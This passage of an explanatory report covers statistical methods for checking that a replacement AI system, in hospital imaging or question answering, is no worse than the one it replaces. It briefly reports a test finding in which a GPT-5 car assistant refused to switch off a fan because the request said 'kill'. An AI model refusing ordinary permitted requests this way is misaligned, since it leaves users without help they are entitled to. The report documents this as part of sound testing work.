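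Suppose the hospital describes each X-ray by three factors: the machine (X-ray room or portable), the patient's age (child, adult or over 65) and the patient's position (standing, sitting or lying). The factors have 2, 3 and 3 values. There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of machine and age, 6 pairs of machine and position, and 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of age and position, or 21 pairs in all. Each X-ray contains three of them. According to last year's log, the workload consisted of nine kinds of X-ray, of which the test set contains six:

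| Machine | Age | Position | In the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray room | Child | Standing | Yes |
| X-ray room | Adult | Standing | Yes |
| X-ray room | Over 65 | Standing | Yes |
| X-ray room | Over 65 | Sitting | Yes |
| Portable | Adult | Lying | Yes |
| Portable | Over 65 | Sitting | Yes |
| X-ray room | Adult | Sitting | No |
| Portable | Child | Lying | No |
| Portable | Over 65 | Lying | No |

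Counting each pair once, however often it occurs, gives this:

| Factors | Possible pairs | In the test set | In the workload but not in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and age | 6 | 5 | Portable + child |
| Machine and position | 6 | 4 | None |
| Age and position | 9 | 5 | Adult + sitting, child + lying, over 65 + lying |
| All | 21 | 14 | 4 pairs |

The test set covers 14 of the 21 pairs, or 67%. This figure isn't very informative by itself, because three of the seven missing pairs, such as a patient standing at a portable machine, didn't occur in the workload either. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a measure that leaves such pairs out. Called set-difference coverage, it is the share of the workload's pairs that are missing from the test set. Here, 4 of the workload's 18 pairs are missing, or 22%. Lower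 is better, and zero would mean that the test set contains every pair in the workload.

To do this count, the hospital needs only the three factors for each X-ray, not the diagnoses or access to either system's internals. It can then use the four missing pairs as a list of images to collect.

The direction of the comparison matters. Lanus and Freeman describe a program trained to classify aircraft in images of Southern California that did worse on images of Northern California. A program trained on the northern images did not do worse on the southern ones. The northern images contained more of the southern pairs than the southern images did of the northern pairs. A hospital can therefore ask a vendor what kinds of images the new system was trained on, then count the pairs in its own workload that those images lack.

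Even careful engineers leave pairs out. Kuhn and colleagues report that engineers used their judgement to put together nearly 7,500 tests for a NASA spacecraft and still missed some pairs. Manually written tests at the train maker Bombardier contained 78.6% of the pairs on average, 57% of the triples and 13% of the combinations of six.

Triples matter because a test set can contain every pair and still lack a kind of case. Suppose the hospital adds an X-ray of an elderly patient lying down in the X-ray room. The test set then contains all three pairs: portable machine with over 65, portable machine with lying down, and over 65 with lying down. It still has no X-ray of an elderly patient lying in bed, taken with a portable machine.

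### What a full count leaves open

A system can fail on a combination of factors even when that combination is in its training data. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network to read upright handwritten digits and then tested it on 10,000 digits rotated by 45 degrees. They described each image by four factors, such as which digit it was and how dense the ink was. For 8,317 of the rotated images, every pair of factor values had already occurred in the training data, but the network read only 49% of them correctly. It read 18% of the other 1,683 correctly, which each had at least one missing pair, so missing pairs were still a good warning of errors.

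The hospital needs several images for each combination, because a learned system may catch a collapsed lung in one elderly bedside patient and miss it in the next. Ordinary software may need only one test per combination. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that many traditional faults are deterministic, so engineers can discover one if the combination that triggers it appears in the tests just once. How many images the hospital needs is a statistical question, which the next section covers.

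The count also depends on the choice of factors. One of the four factors in the digits experiment was an image's position on a map of the images made by a second neural network. When Cody and colleagues left this factor out, coverage no longer correlated with accuracy, because the remaining factors hardly change when a digit is rotated. A hospital that left out the factor that mattered could get a perfect count that was no help in finding gaps.

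### A gap on one make of mammography machine

The make of the imaging machine is an easy factor to overlook. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program, ProFound AI from iCAD, on 22,673 mammograms from the screening programme of the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The program gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100. The images came from three models of machine, made by Siemens, GE and Philips, and the program was licensed for all three.

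Blum and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. It was 23 for all the machines together. They then repeated the search for each machine.

| Machine | Cancers | Sensitivity with a threshold of 23 | Machine's own threshold | Sensitivity with own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 90.5% | 37 | 87.8% |
| GE | 21 | 90.5% | 30 | 90.5% |
| Philips | 35 | 65.7% | 16 | 77.1% |
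| All | 130 | 83.8% | | 85.4% |

With one threshold, the program missed 12 of the 35 cancers on Philips images. The Philips cancers don't seem to have been unusually hard to see, since the radiologists had found 33 of them at screening. If the program had replaced the radiologists, it would have missed 12 of the cancers they found and caught the two they missed. On the Siemens and GE machines together, it would have missed four cancers they found and caught eight they missed.

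The gap is much less obvious in the total. Across all three machines, cancers found per 1,000 women would have fallen from 5.07 to 4.81, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Separate thresholds only partly restored detection. The lower threshold for Philips recovered four cancers, but the higher one for Siemens missed two that the previous threshold of 23 caught. Keeping 23 for Siemens would have flagged 23.5% of the Siemens mammograms instead of 12.9%. If the program ranks a cancer among the healthy images, any threshold low enough to catch it will also cause many false alarms. A later section covers other ways that resetting thresholds after a swap affects the workflow.

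The samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the Philips sensitivity (48% to 81%) lies just below the Siemens interval (81.5% to 96%). With separate thresholds, the intervals overlap widely. Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same images they used to measure the result, which probably makes the separate thresholds look somewhat better than they are.

They suspect that the program had too little training on Philips images, but they can't rule out other causes, such as image quality. An iCAD executive told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. iCAD had published no detailed information about its training data, so buyers could not have compared it with a list of their own machines.

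The median score of all Philips mammograms was 3, compared with 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE. A hospital can make that comparison within days of installing a new system, before it knows who has cancer. A difference in scores doesn't prove that the system misses more cases, but it can help the hospital decide which mammograms to investigate.

The study also left out the 4,256 examinations from one site, because the machine there was incompatible with the program until September 2023, and another 485 that the program couldn't process. Such cases need to be counted separately, like the CT scans that the MeVis tool rejected.

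### Testing one behaviour at a time

Counting combinations works best for cases with a few recorded properties. For a system that takes free text or carries out instructions, listing behaviours is often more practical. A behavioural test suite contains a group of test cases for each thing the system should do. The hospital's suite might include pairs of images that differ only in brightness and should get the same flag. It might also include images of patients with a chest tube, which the software should not mistake for a collapsed lung. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) credits an earlier method, CheckList, with showing that such suites help practitioners find more defects, including important ones that average accuracy can hide.

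A test suite covers only the behaviours its writers thought of. *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (2026) examines an even more basic problem in ordinary software, where developers document behaviours and then overlook them in their tests. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) instead uses a program to generate varied test requests. One of its case studies tested a car assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The assistant refused a request to turn off a reading light, shut down the climate control and "kill the fan", probably because it interpreted "kill" as malicious. A test engineer working from the manual would have written "switch off the fan" and missed the failure. The researchers grouped the failures and showed them to a BMW expert on conversational assistants, who judged every type to be realistic.

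A system can also pass a test suite and still fail on many combinations that the suite doesn't include. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how many such failures a suite can miss. They made 441 versions of each of 1,500 questions about photographs: the original, 20 with a damaged image, 20 with a misspelt or badly formatted question, and all 400 combinations of the two. Because they ran every version, they could see which failures any smaller suite would have missed.

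The models Wan and Wang tested included Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and its successor, Qwen3-VL. Of the questions that passed in their original form and under all 40 single changes, more than a quarter failed under at least one combination of changes. Adding the 25 strongest combinations to the suite still left some failures undetected. Of the questions that passed those as well, 14% failed under another combination with the older model and 11% with the newer one. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang ran them again, so most were not random variation.

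Test suites built to contain every pair of values, with 25 tests per question, found only 53% to 57% of the questions that failed in some combination. Starting with the strongest combinations found 65% to 68%, and starting with the combinations that other models had failed most often found about 80%. An organisation replacing a system should therefore keep the old system's test results, because they are a good guide to where to test the new one first.

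Wan and Wang also treated the step from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL as a replacement. The older model had passed all 441 versions of 385 questions. The newer one failed at least one version of 78 of these, or 20%, although it was more accurate on the original questions (75.6% against 71.5%). The number of losses that a tester would have seen depends on the suite:

| Versions in the test | Lost questions found |
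|---|---|
| Original only | 10 |
| Original and single changes | 42 |
| All 441 | 78 |

Requiring success on all 441 versions is a strict standard, and a user who sends a clean photo and a correctly typed question would notice only the ten losses. By the same standard, the newer model also gained 181 questions. But if the workflow receives blurred photos from people typing on their phones, a comparison on clean inputs would miss most of the losses.

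These answers also have to be graded, usually by another language model because there are millions of them. Wan and Wang rechecked 71 failures on which a question's status depended and upheld 57. In four of the others, the grading model had rejected an answer it should have accepted. The remaining ten were mostly disputes about wording or problems with the input.

### Searching for weak groups automatically

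A program can search the results for groups of cases on which a system does badly, instead of someone choosing the strata beforehand. Machine-learning researchers call such a group an error slice. For a replacement, the hospital would search the lost cases, rather than all the errors, to see whether they have something in common.

Many of these methods look for clusters of errors in a neural network's internal representations, where similar cases lie close together. Some then use a separate language model to describe what the cases in a cluster share. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that such a description may have little to do with why the system failed. Their method works on systems that first estimate concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then base the diagnosis on those estimates. It identifies the concepts that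 most influence the wrong diagnoses, groups the errors by their scores on these concepts, and labels each group with the concepts that best define it. Konforti and colleagues report that it recovers known biases better than earlier methods. However, few commercial products are likely to base their diagnoses on such concepts, and a hospital buying one would need access to the concept scores.

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a person to the search to confirm whether particular cases belong to a suspected group. This seems sensible for medical images, where a radiologist could quickly tell whether the lost cases in a cluster belong together.

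A program that tries many groupings will find some that look bad by luck. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents a check for this called JANUS. For each yes-or-no property on a fixed list, it computes the difference in error rates between the cases that have the property and those that don't. It then shuffles the yes and no labels among the cases and recomputes the differences to see how large they get by chance. A property that stands out must then show a difference of at least ten percentage points, in the same direction, on a second set of cases.

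JANUS easily confirmed a pattern that Repantis and colleagues had planted in 160 questions that required looking up codes in tables. Claude Haiku 4.5 incorrectly answered 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed no patterns in samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks.

That second result is weak evidence that the model had no weak groups. In simulations with samples of these sizes, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. A difference had to reach 36 to 47 points, depending on the sample, to be confirmed about 80% of the time. An automatic search through dozens of properties might well have missed the 25-point gap between Philips and the other machines in St. Gallen, which was measured among 130 cancers. Blum and colleagues found it because they had set out to compare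 the machines, and a comparison chosen in advance needs fewer cases than a search. A search also can't find a group that has no cases in the test results, so the hospital still needs its list.

### Weighing cases by frequency and harm

A count of untested pairs gives each one the same weight, whether it comes up every day or once a year, and whether a miss causes a short delay or a death.

Changing only the proportions of cases in a test can change its result. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a test of 100 cats and 900 dogs. At Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, its accuracy is 90.7%. Wiesbrock proposes attaching a probability to each item in the description of the operating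 domain, so that testers can draw cases in realistic proportions or reweight existing results.

Realistic proportions have a drawback of their own, since they give rare cases very little weight. The National Academies committee notes that machine-learning systems already tend to do worse on rare cases, because training rewards a low average error. It argues that error rates should be much lower in scenarios where failure does more harm. For a replacement, we can put frequency and harm together in a weighted loss:

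weighted loss = sum over all strata of (frequency × severity × probability that the old system succeeds and the new one fails)

Severity here measures how bad a miss is relative to a reference case. The probability has to come from a paired comparison. Replacing it with the probability that the new system succeeds and the old one fails gives the weighted gain.

Suppose the hospital sorts 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung into three strata. It rates patients on a ventilator as high severity, because the machine can push more air into the chest and quickly make a missed collapse much worse.

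| Stratum | Patients | Severity | Lost | Gained | Lost × severity | Gained × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small collapse, no ventilator | 700 | 1 | 14 | 70 | 14 | 70 |
| Large collapse, no ventilator | 250 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| On a ventilator | 50 | 50 | 5 | 1 | 250 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | | 29 | 81 | 314 | 170 |

The new system catches 52 more patients per 1,000 than the old one, so average sensitivity rises by 5.2 percentage points. However, the weighted loss is 0.314 per patient and the weighted gain is only 0.170, so by this measure the switch does more harm than good. Most of the loss comes from the ventilator patients, who contribute 0.05 × 50 × 0.10 = 0.25.

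The severity of 50 is a judgement, and a doctor might reasonably choose 10 or 100. The hospital can avoid some of the argument by finding the severity at which the answer changes. If the severity for ventilator patients is w, the loss is 64 + 5w and the gain is 120 + w, which are equal when w is 14. Given these numbers, anyone who thinks missing a collapse in a ventilator patient is more than 14 times as bad as missing a small one should oppose the switch.

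The result is uncertain because it depends heavily on the five losses among 50 ventilator patients. With only two losses, the weighted gain would have been slightly larger than the loss.

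## How much testing shows that the replacement is no worse than an agreed margin?

On the fictional hospital's 30 bedside images, the old system flagged 26 collapsed lungs and the new one flagged 18. The new system missed 11 that the old one had flagged, and flagged 3 that the old one had missed. McNemar's test treats those 14 cases as fair coin tosses, and a split at least as lopsided as 11 to 3 has a probability of 5.7%. That is above the usual 5% cut-off, so the vendor could truthfully report "no significant difference" on bedside images.

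A finding of "no significant difference" means only that chance could plausibly have produced the result. A much worse system could have produced it too. The finding is also easier to get with less testing. If the hospital had tried half as many images and got a split of 5 to 1, the p-value would have been 22%.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculate how often an organisation would accept a replacement that falls short by more than the agreed margin. Suppose the share of cases the new system handles is 20 percentage points lower than the old one's, the organisation would tolerate a shortfall of 5 points, and the test is small, with a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) of 10 points. The organisation will accept the replacement 56% of the time if it rejects only when the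 test proves an excessive shortfall, but less than 0.1% of the time if it requires proof that the shortfall is tolerable.

### Reversing the burden of proof

A non-inferiority test demands that proof. Write d for the share of cases the new system handles minus the share the old one handles, and Δ for the margin, the largest shortfall the organisation will accept. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out the two hypotheses for a candidate model and a reference model:

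- H₀: d ≤ −Δ. The new system is worse by the margin or more.
- H₁: d > −Δ. Any shortfall is smaller than the margin.

The tester assumes H₀ until the data rule it out. To check this, the tester computes a confidence interval for d, and the new system passes if the lower end is above −Δ. A system whose true shortfall equals the margin will pass 2.5% of the time with a 95% interval and 5% of the time with a 90% interval.

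An equivalence test also sets a limit in the other direction. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against d ≤ −Δ and one against d ≥ Δ, and the systems count as equivalent if both succeed. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −Δ and Δ. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) does this with limits of 3 points in either direction. For detection, the non-inferiority test is usually the right one, because catching more collapsed lungs is an improvement. Equivalence makes more sense for measures such as the number of alarms per day, where a rise could overwhelm the staff and a fall could mean missed cases.

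*MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) applied the non-inferiority rule, with a margin of 3 points, to two possible replacements for the language model in a program that answers questions about long past conversations. GLM 5.3 flash passed, answering 462 of 500 questions correctly against 463 for the existing model. Muse Spark 1.3, tested on 269 questions, did not pass. That result was inconclusive, so Muse Spark 1.3 may still be good enough, but under the rule the existing model stays until testing shows that the replacement is within the margin.

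### The interval for a paired comparison

To get the interval, give each case a score of −1 if the switch loses it, +1 if the switch gains it, and 0 otherwise. The average score is d. With n cases, its standard error is:

standard error = √( (lost + gained) − (lost − gained)² / n ) / n

The 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below d to 1.96 above it. (This is an approximation, and a poor one when there are only a handful of lost and gained cases.) Here is the calculation for the mammography update that Larsen and colleagues studied in Norway, again counting a score of 10 as handling the case:

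| | Interval cancers | Screen-detected cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 737 |
| Lost | 24 | 11 |
| Gained | 23 | 58 |
| Difference (d) | −0.5 points | +6.4 points |
| Standard error | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 95% interval | −7.2 to +6.2 | +4.2 to +8.5 |
| McNemar's test, p-value | 1.0 | below 0.000001 |
| Within a 5-point margin? | Not shown | Yes |

The two versions disagreed on 47 interval cancers, which split 24 to 23, as evenly as an odd number can, so McNemar's test gives the highest possible p-value. But the data are also compatible with the new version finding 7 fewer of every 100 interval cancers, so a programme that had agreed on a margin of 5 percentage points could not claim to have met it.

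Ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty. An analyst who treated the two versions' results as coming from two separate groups of 200 women would get an interval of about 10 points either side instead of 7. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, warn about this error in tests of compressed language models. When two models are each right about half the time and differ on a tenth of the questions, the error more than doubles the apparent uncertainty.

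The update clearly raised detection of the screen-detected cancers overall, and it passes any margin because even the lower end of the interval is an improvement. But d measures only the balance of gains and losses, so the loss rate needs its own interval. The update lost 11 of all 737 cases, or 1.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 2.7%. A programme that cares about lost cases can set a second limit for them. This update would meet a limit of 3% of all cases but couldn't be shown to meet one of 2%.

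### Disagreement and sample size

If two systems are truly equal on average, the standard error is roughly the square root of the disagreement rate divided by n, where the disagreement rate is the share of cases that are either lost or gained. For an 80% chance of passing with a 95% interval, the number of cases needed is about:

n = 7.85 × disagreement rate / margin²

| Disagreement rate | 5-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
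|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 160 | 980 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 310 | 2,000 | 7,800 |
| 23.5% (Norwegian interval cancers) | 740 | 4,600 | 18,400 |
| 40% | 1,260 | 7,800 | 31,400 |

Doubling the disagreement between the systems doubles the required sample size, and halving the margin quadruples it. Two systems with the same average score can therefore need very different amounts of testing, depending on how many cases only one of them gets right.

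The Norwegian sample had 200 interval cancers, collected from two breast centres over ten years. Collecting 740 at the same rate would take about 435,000 examinations. The national programme screens about 250,000 women a year, so it could do that many examinations in under two years, but the cancers could take up to two more years to appear. No hospital could test a margin of 1 point on its own.

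Language models' answers also vary between runs, which adds some disagreement. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged Llama model, or moved it to other hardware or software, 1.3% to 2.8% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. Yadav found that repeating identical requests changed 1.5% to 2.3% of the grades.

A large sample doesn't have to mean a lot of expert labelling, because every lost or gained case is one where the two systems disagree. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test based on this. Both systems run on unlabelled cases, and if the share on which they disagree is smaller than the margin, the new system passes without any labels. Otherwise, experts label a sample of the disagreements. In trials on replayed data, 56% of the harmless updates passed without labels, and those that needed labels took a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when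 experts labelled cases at random. The method doesn't cover free-text answers, where two differently worded outputs may be equally good. Most of the updates tested were retrained or adjusted versions of one model, and switching vendors will usually produce more disagreement.

Adding easy cases is a bad way to reduce the number of hard cases needed. If 800 easy cancers, which both versions catch, are added to the 200 Norwegian interval cancers, the lost and gained counts stay at 24 and 23, but n rises to 1,000 and the interval shrinks to between −1.4 and +1.2 points. The update now passes a 2-point margin, though its results on the original 200 cancers haven't changed. Drug trials can have a related problem, called a lack of assay sensitivity. *Through the looking glass* explains that a trial unable to tell an effective drug from an ineffective one will tend to show non-inferiority, since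 it finds no difference between any two drugs. A margin is therefore meaningful only for a stated mix of cases.

### Who sets the margin

Medicine has the longest experience with margins. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014), American and European drug regulators ask for two numbers. The first, M1, limits how much of the old drug's advantage over a placebo can be lost, typically preserving at least half. The second, M2, is the largest loss that is clinically acceptable given the new drug's other advantages. The margin is the smaller of the two.

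The hospital could reason in the same way. Suppose its doctors would treat 70 of every 100 collapsed lungs in time without any software, and treat 80 with the old system. A margin of 10 points would then allow a replacement no better than having no software. Preserving half the benefit gives a margin of 5 points. Next, the hospital asks its doctors how many extra late treatments they would accept in exchange for whatever else the new system offers. If they say 2 in 100, the margin is 2 points.

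M1 needs evidence of what happens without the old system, and that evidence goes out of date. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* notes that a drug's advantage over placebo may have shrunk since it was last measured. Software's advantage could shrink too if the radiologists who work with it have improved. M2 is a matter of opinion, and EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, objected to it for that reason in comments on a draft FDA guideline. It argued that M1 should suffice, because the purpose of such a trial is to show that the new drug works at all. That argument doesn't apply to the hospital, which already has a system that works and wants to know how much it would lose by replacing it.

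Margins in drug trials have been wide. Among 112 trials with a yes-or-no outcome, Gladstone and Vach found a median margin of 10 percentage points and an average success rate of 82% on the old treatment. In a trial with those figures, failures could rise from 18% to almost 28% and the new treatment would still count as "non-inferior". In their simulations, if 69% of new treatments were truly worse than the old ones, about 52% of those that passed would be worse. Most of these would be only slightly worse, which a margin permits, but patients on average would not be protected from a decline.

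The people accountable for missed cases should set the margin, and they have to do it before seeing results. Otherwise someone could see that the Norwegian interval ends at −7.2 and then choose a margin of 7.5 points so that the replacement passes. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* states that its 3-point margin was chosen after the data were collected, so its verdicts are more descriptions than tests.

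### Drift over successive replacements

A system that passes with a small shortfall becomes the standard for the next one. Suppose the hospital's original system catches 80% of collapsed lungs and the hospital replaces it five times, each time comparing the new system with its immediate predecessor and allowing a 5-point margin. If each new system is truly 2 points worse than its predecessor, sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% over the five replacements. With 1,000 collapsed lungs per test and 10% disagreement, each replacement has about an 85% chance of passing. All five pass about 45% of the time, leaving the hospital with a 10-point loss, twice its margin.

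Drug researchers call this biocreep. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the reference drug's original placebo trials. For the hospital, this means testing every candidate against the original 80%. The second replacement, 4 points below that, would usually fail, and the third almost always would.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for medical AI. In one simulation, a manufacturer proposed a series of updates that alternated between lowering sensitivity and lowering specificity by 2.5 points, each time raising the other measure by 1.25 points. Each update looked acceptable because it improved one measure and kept the other within its 5-point margin, but every two updates lowered both measures by a net 1.25 points.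 When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures ended up well below where they had started.

Comparing updates with a fixed reference can also allow earlier gains to be lost. In a second simulation, the updates improved for a long time and then alternately declined and improved. A regulator who compared them only with the first version did not prevent the declines, because almost any update was still better than that version. Feng and colleagues therefore require each update to pass against every version approved so far. This stopped the drift in their simulations and still let most of the good updates through.

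Comparing the two systems is harder if the old one no longer exists. Before the vendor switches it off, the hospital can record its outputs on a fixed archive of images and compare all later candidates with that record. The archive will become less representative as the hospital adopts new X-ray machines whose images the old system never processed.

### Replacing Claude 3 Haiku

In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Verint, had to replace the model behind its question-answering service, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement. The service handles an average of 5.3 million chats a month in six regions, mostly for call-centre staff who need an answer while a customer waits. Eleven models passed a first screening for cost, privacy and legal risk.

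The comparison used an internal set of customer-service questions and 200 questions from HotpotQA, a public test. (The text gives the size of the internal set as 51, but the published percentages fit 94.) Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, graded the answers. To check its grading, three people graded a sample of answers from all the models by hand. On the internal questions, the automatic grader accepted an estimated 90% of the right answers and 38% of the wrong ones. The 38% estimate is based on only 14 wrong answers, and its 90% interval runs from 19% to 58%.

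Casey and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation to include this uncertainty in the comparison. They drew a plausible pair of error rates for the grader and used Bayes' theorem to turn each verdict into a probability that the answer was right. With the rates above, that probability is 0.71 for an accepted answer and 0.13 for a rejected one. They then averaged the differences between the two models over all the questions, added the sampling error, and repeated the process with other pairs of error rates. The spread of the results gives a 90% interval for the difference.

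Verint eliminated both of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models early because they couldn't reliably produce the required output format. It rejected Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was too slow, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode on because it broke the style rules too often. It rejected Amazon's Nova Micro and Nova Lite and Google's Gemma 3 27B on correctness. The written procedure eliminates any model with a "measurable decrease" in correctness on any test set, but the stated reason for rejecting these three was that their intervals include negative values, so nobody could confidently say they improved on the old model. The table applies both rules, and a 5-point margin for comparison, to these three models and the two that Verint chose.

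| Candidate | Change on internal questions (90% interval) | Change on HotpotQA (90% interval) | Reject if measurably worse | 5-point margin | Require confident improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | −9.3 (−15.9 to −3.6) | −1.3 (−5.6 to +3.0) | Out | Out | Out |
| Nova Lite | +0.7 (−4.8 to +6.4) | +2.4 (−1.9 to +6.8) | In | In | Out |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 (−4.8 to +6.0) | +3.4 (−0.7 to +7.6) | In | In | Out |
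| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 (+0.2 to +10.1) | +4.8 (+0.7 to +9.0) | In | In | In |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 (+4.2 to +16.2) | +6.4 (+2.7 to +10.3) | In | In | In |

The written rule is again the "no significant difference" rule, which gets easier to pass as the test gets smaller. The rule Verint applied is so strict that it would reject a perfect copy of Claude 3 Haiku, because the interval for the difference between them would include zero. That strictness did no harm here because enough candidates were clearly better. Verint made Qwen3-32B the main replacement and chose Nova 2 Lite for work that involves files. Casey and colleagues concede that the small test sets may have eliminated some models unnecessarily. An organisation with no clearly better candidate would have had to choose a margin.

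It would also have needed a different correction. A grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 38% of wrong ones shrinks real differences. If one model is truly 19 points worse, the share of its answers that the grader accepts falls by only about 10 points. The Bayesian calculation then reduces those 10 points to about 6, because it starts by giving every answer a 50% chance of being right, whichever model wrote it. This shrinkage doesn't change which model comes out ahead, so it matters little when the margin is zero. With a 5-point margin, it could make a large loss look nearly acceptable, so the "in" verdicts for Nova Lite and Gemma under that margin are doubtful.

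The standard correction is to scale the difference back up, but this requires the grader to have the same error rates for both models. Casey and colleagues also assume this, and argue that it is reasonable because their grader can see reference material. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested the assumption on AI agents that fix software bugs, where running the code shows whether a fix works. The assumption was false for all three graders in the main analysis. They were more likely to accept a failed fix when a more capable agent had written it, which would make a newer model look better than it is. When Li corrected the new version's results with error rates measured on the old version, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Casey and colleagues used a better method, sampling answers from all the models, but the sample was too small to estimate each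 model's error rates separately. Li recommends having people check both versions' current answers to the same tasks.

### Many strata and many candidates

An organisation that checks 20 strata separately for significant harm, at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed (1 − 0.95²⁰). The standard correction is to require stronger evidence in each stratum, such as a p-value below 0.25% instead of 5%. This reduces false alarms but makes real harm easier to miss. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the replacement was 2.2 points worse in one stratum, slightly more than the 2-point margin allowed. An organisation that accepted any system without proven harm accepted this one 93% of the time when that was the only stratum, and 99.7% of the time when there were also 31 healthy strata and the organisation corrected for all 32.

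If the organisation instead requires the new system to pass a non-inferiority test in every stratum, it does not need to correct for multiple tests. A system that is unacceptable in some stratum would have to pass the test there, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many strata there are. In the same simulation with 32 strata, the unacceptable system passed under this rule 2.6% of the time.

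Requiring a replacement to pass in every stratum will often reject good systems. A system with a 90% chance of passing in each of 20 independent strata has only a 12% chance of passing in all of them. To raise that to 90%, if the two systems disagree on 10% of cases and the margin is 5 points, the hospital would need about 820 collapsed lungs per stratum, or more than 16,000 altogether. A single test on the overall average would need 420. When Zhang and colleagues tried the procedure on real models that read handwritten digits, no update passed, because there were too few test images. A hospital will probably have to reserve separate tests for a few strata where a miss does the most harm, such as patients on ventilators, and accept wider margins or weaker evidence elsewhere.

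Testing more candidates also makes it more likely that a bad system will pass by chance. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the margin allowed. When they tested each one at the 5% level on the same cases, at least one passed 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3%.

Picking the top scorer also exaggerates how good it is. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, simulated developers who choose the best of several updates and adopt it if it beats the current model on the same data. On fresh data, 12.5% to 25.6% of the adopted updates were no better than the old model, depending on the collection of datasets. Among updates with an apparent gain of half a point or less, 38% to 64% were no better. An organisation can avoid this by choosing the candidate on one set of cases and testing it on another. Verint compared all its candidates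 on the same questions, and Nova 2 Lite cleared zero on the internal set by only 0.2 points, so its improvement there may well have been luck.

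## What can be known about failures too rare to appear in a test?

At Verint's volume of 5.3 million chats a month, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 chats would happen about 530 times a month. A test of 300 questions would have only a 3% chance of containing one. If the old model never failed in that way, each of those 530 chats is a lost case, and a paired comparison of ordinary size will probably miss the problem.

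### No failures in n cases

Suppose a system fails on a share p of all cases. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean cases, we can work out how large p could be before such a run becomes implausible, say less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

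p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n test cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that it fails on fewer than 1 case in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim then takes about 47,000 cases.

The rule also applies to lost cases. If the fictional hospital runs both systems on 1,000 collapsed lungs and finds no lost case, switching could still lose up to 0.3% of cases.

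Only independent cases count towards n. Ten X-rays of one patient, or ten rewordings of one question, may provide little more evidence than a single case. The 3/n bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. Verint's automatic grader accepted an estimated 38% of the wrong answers, and if a grader like that finds no failures in n answers, the bound rises to 3/(0.62n), or about 4.8/n. If the grader always misses one type of failure, the test provides no evidence about that type, however many answers pass.

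### Where testing runs out

Aviation engineers ran into this problem early, because they wanted flight-control software to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

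The same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to observe one failure in software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average wait would be 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

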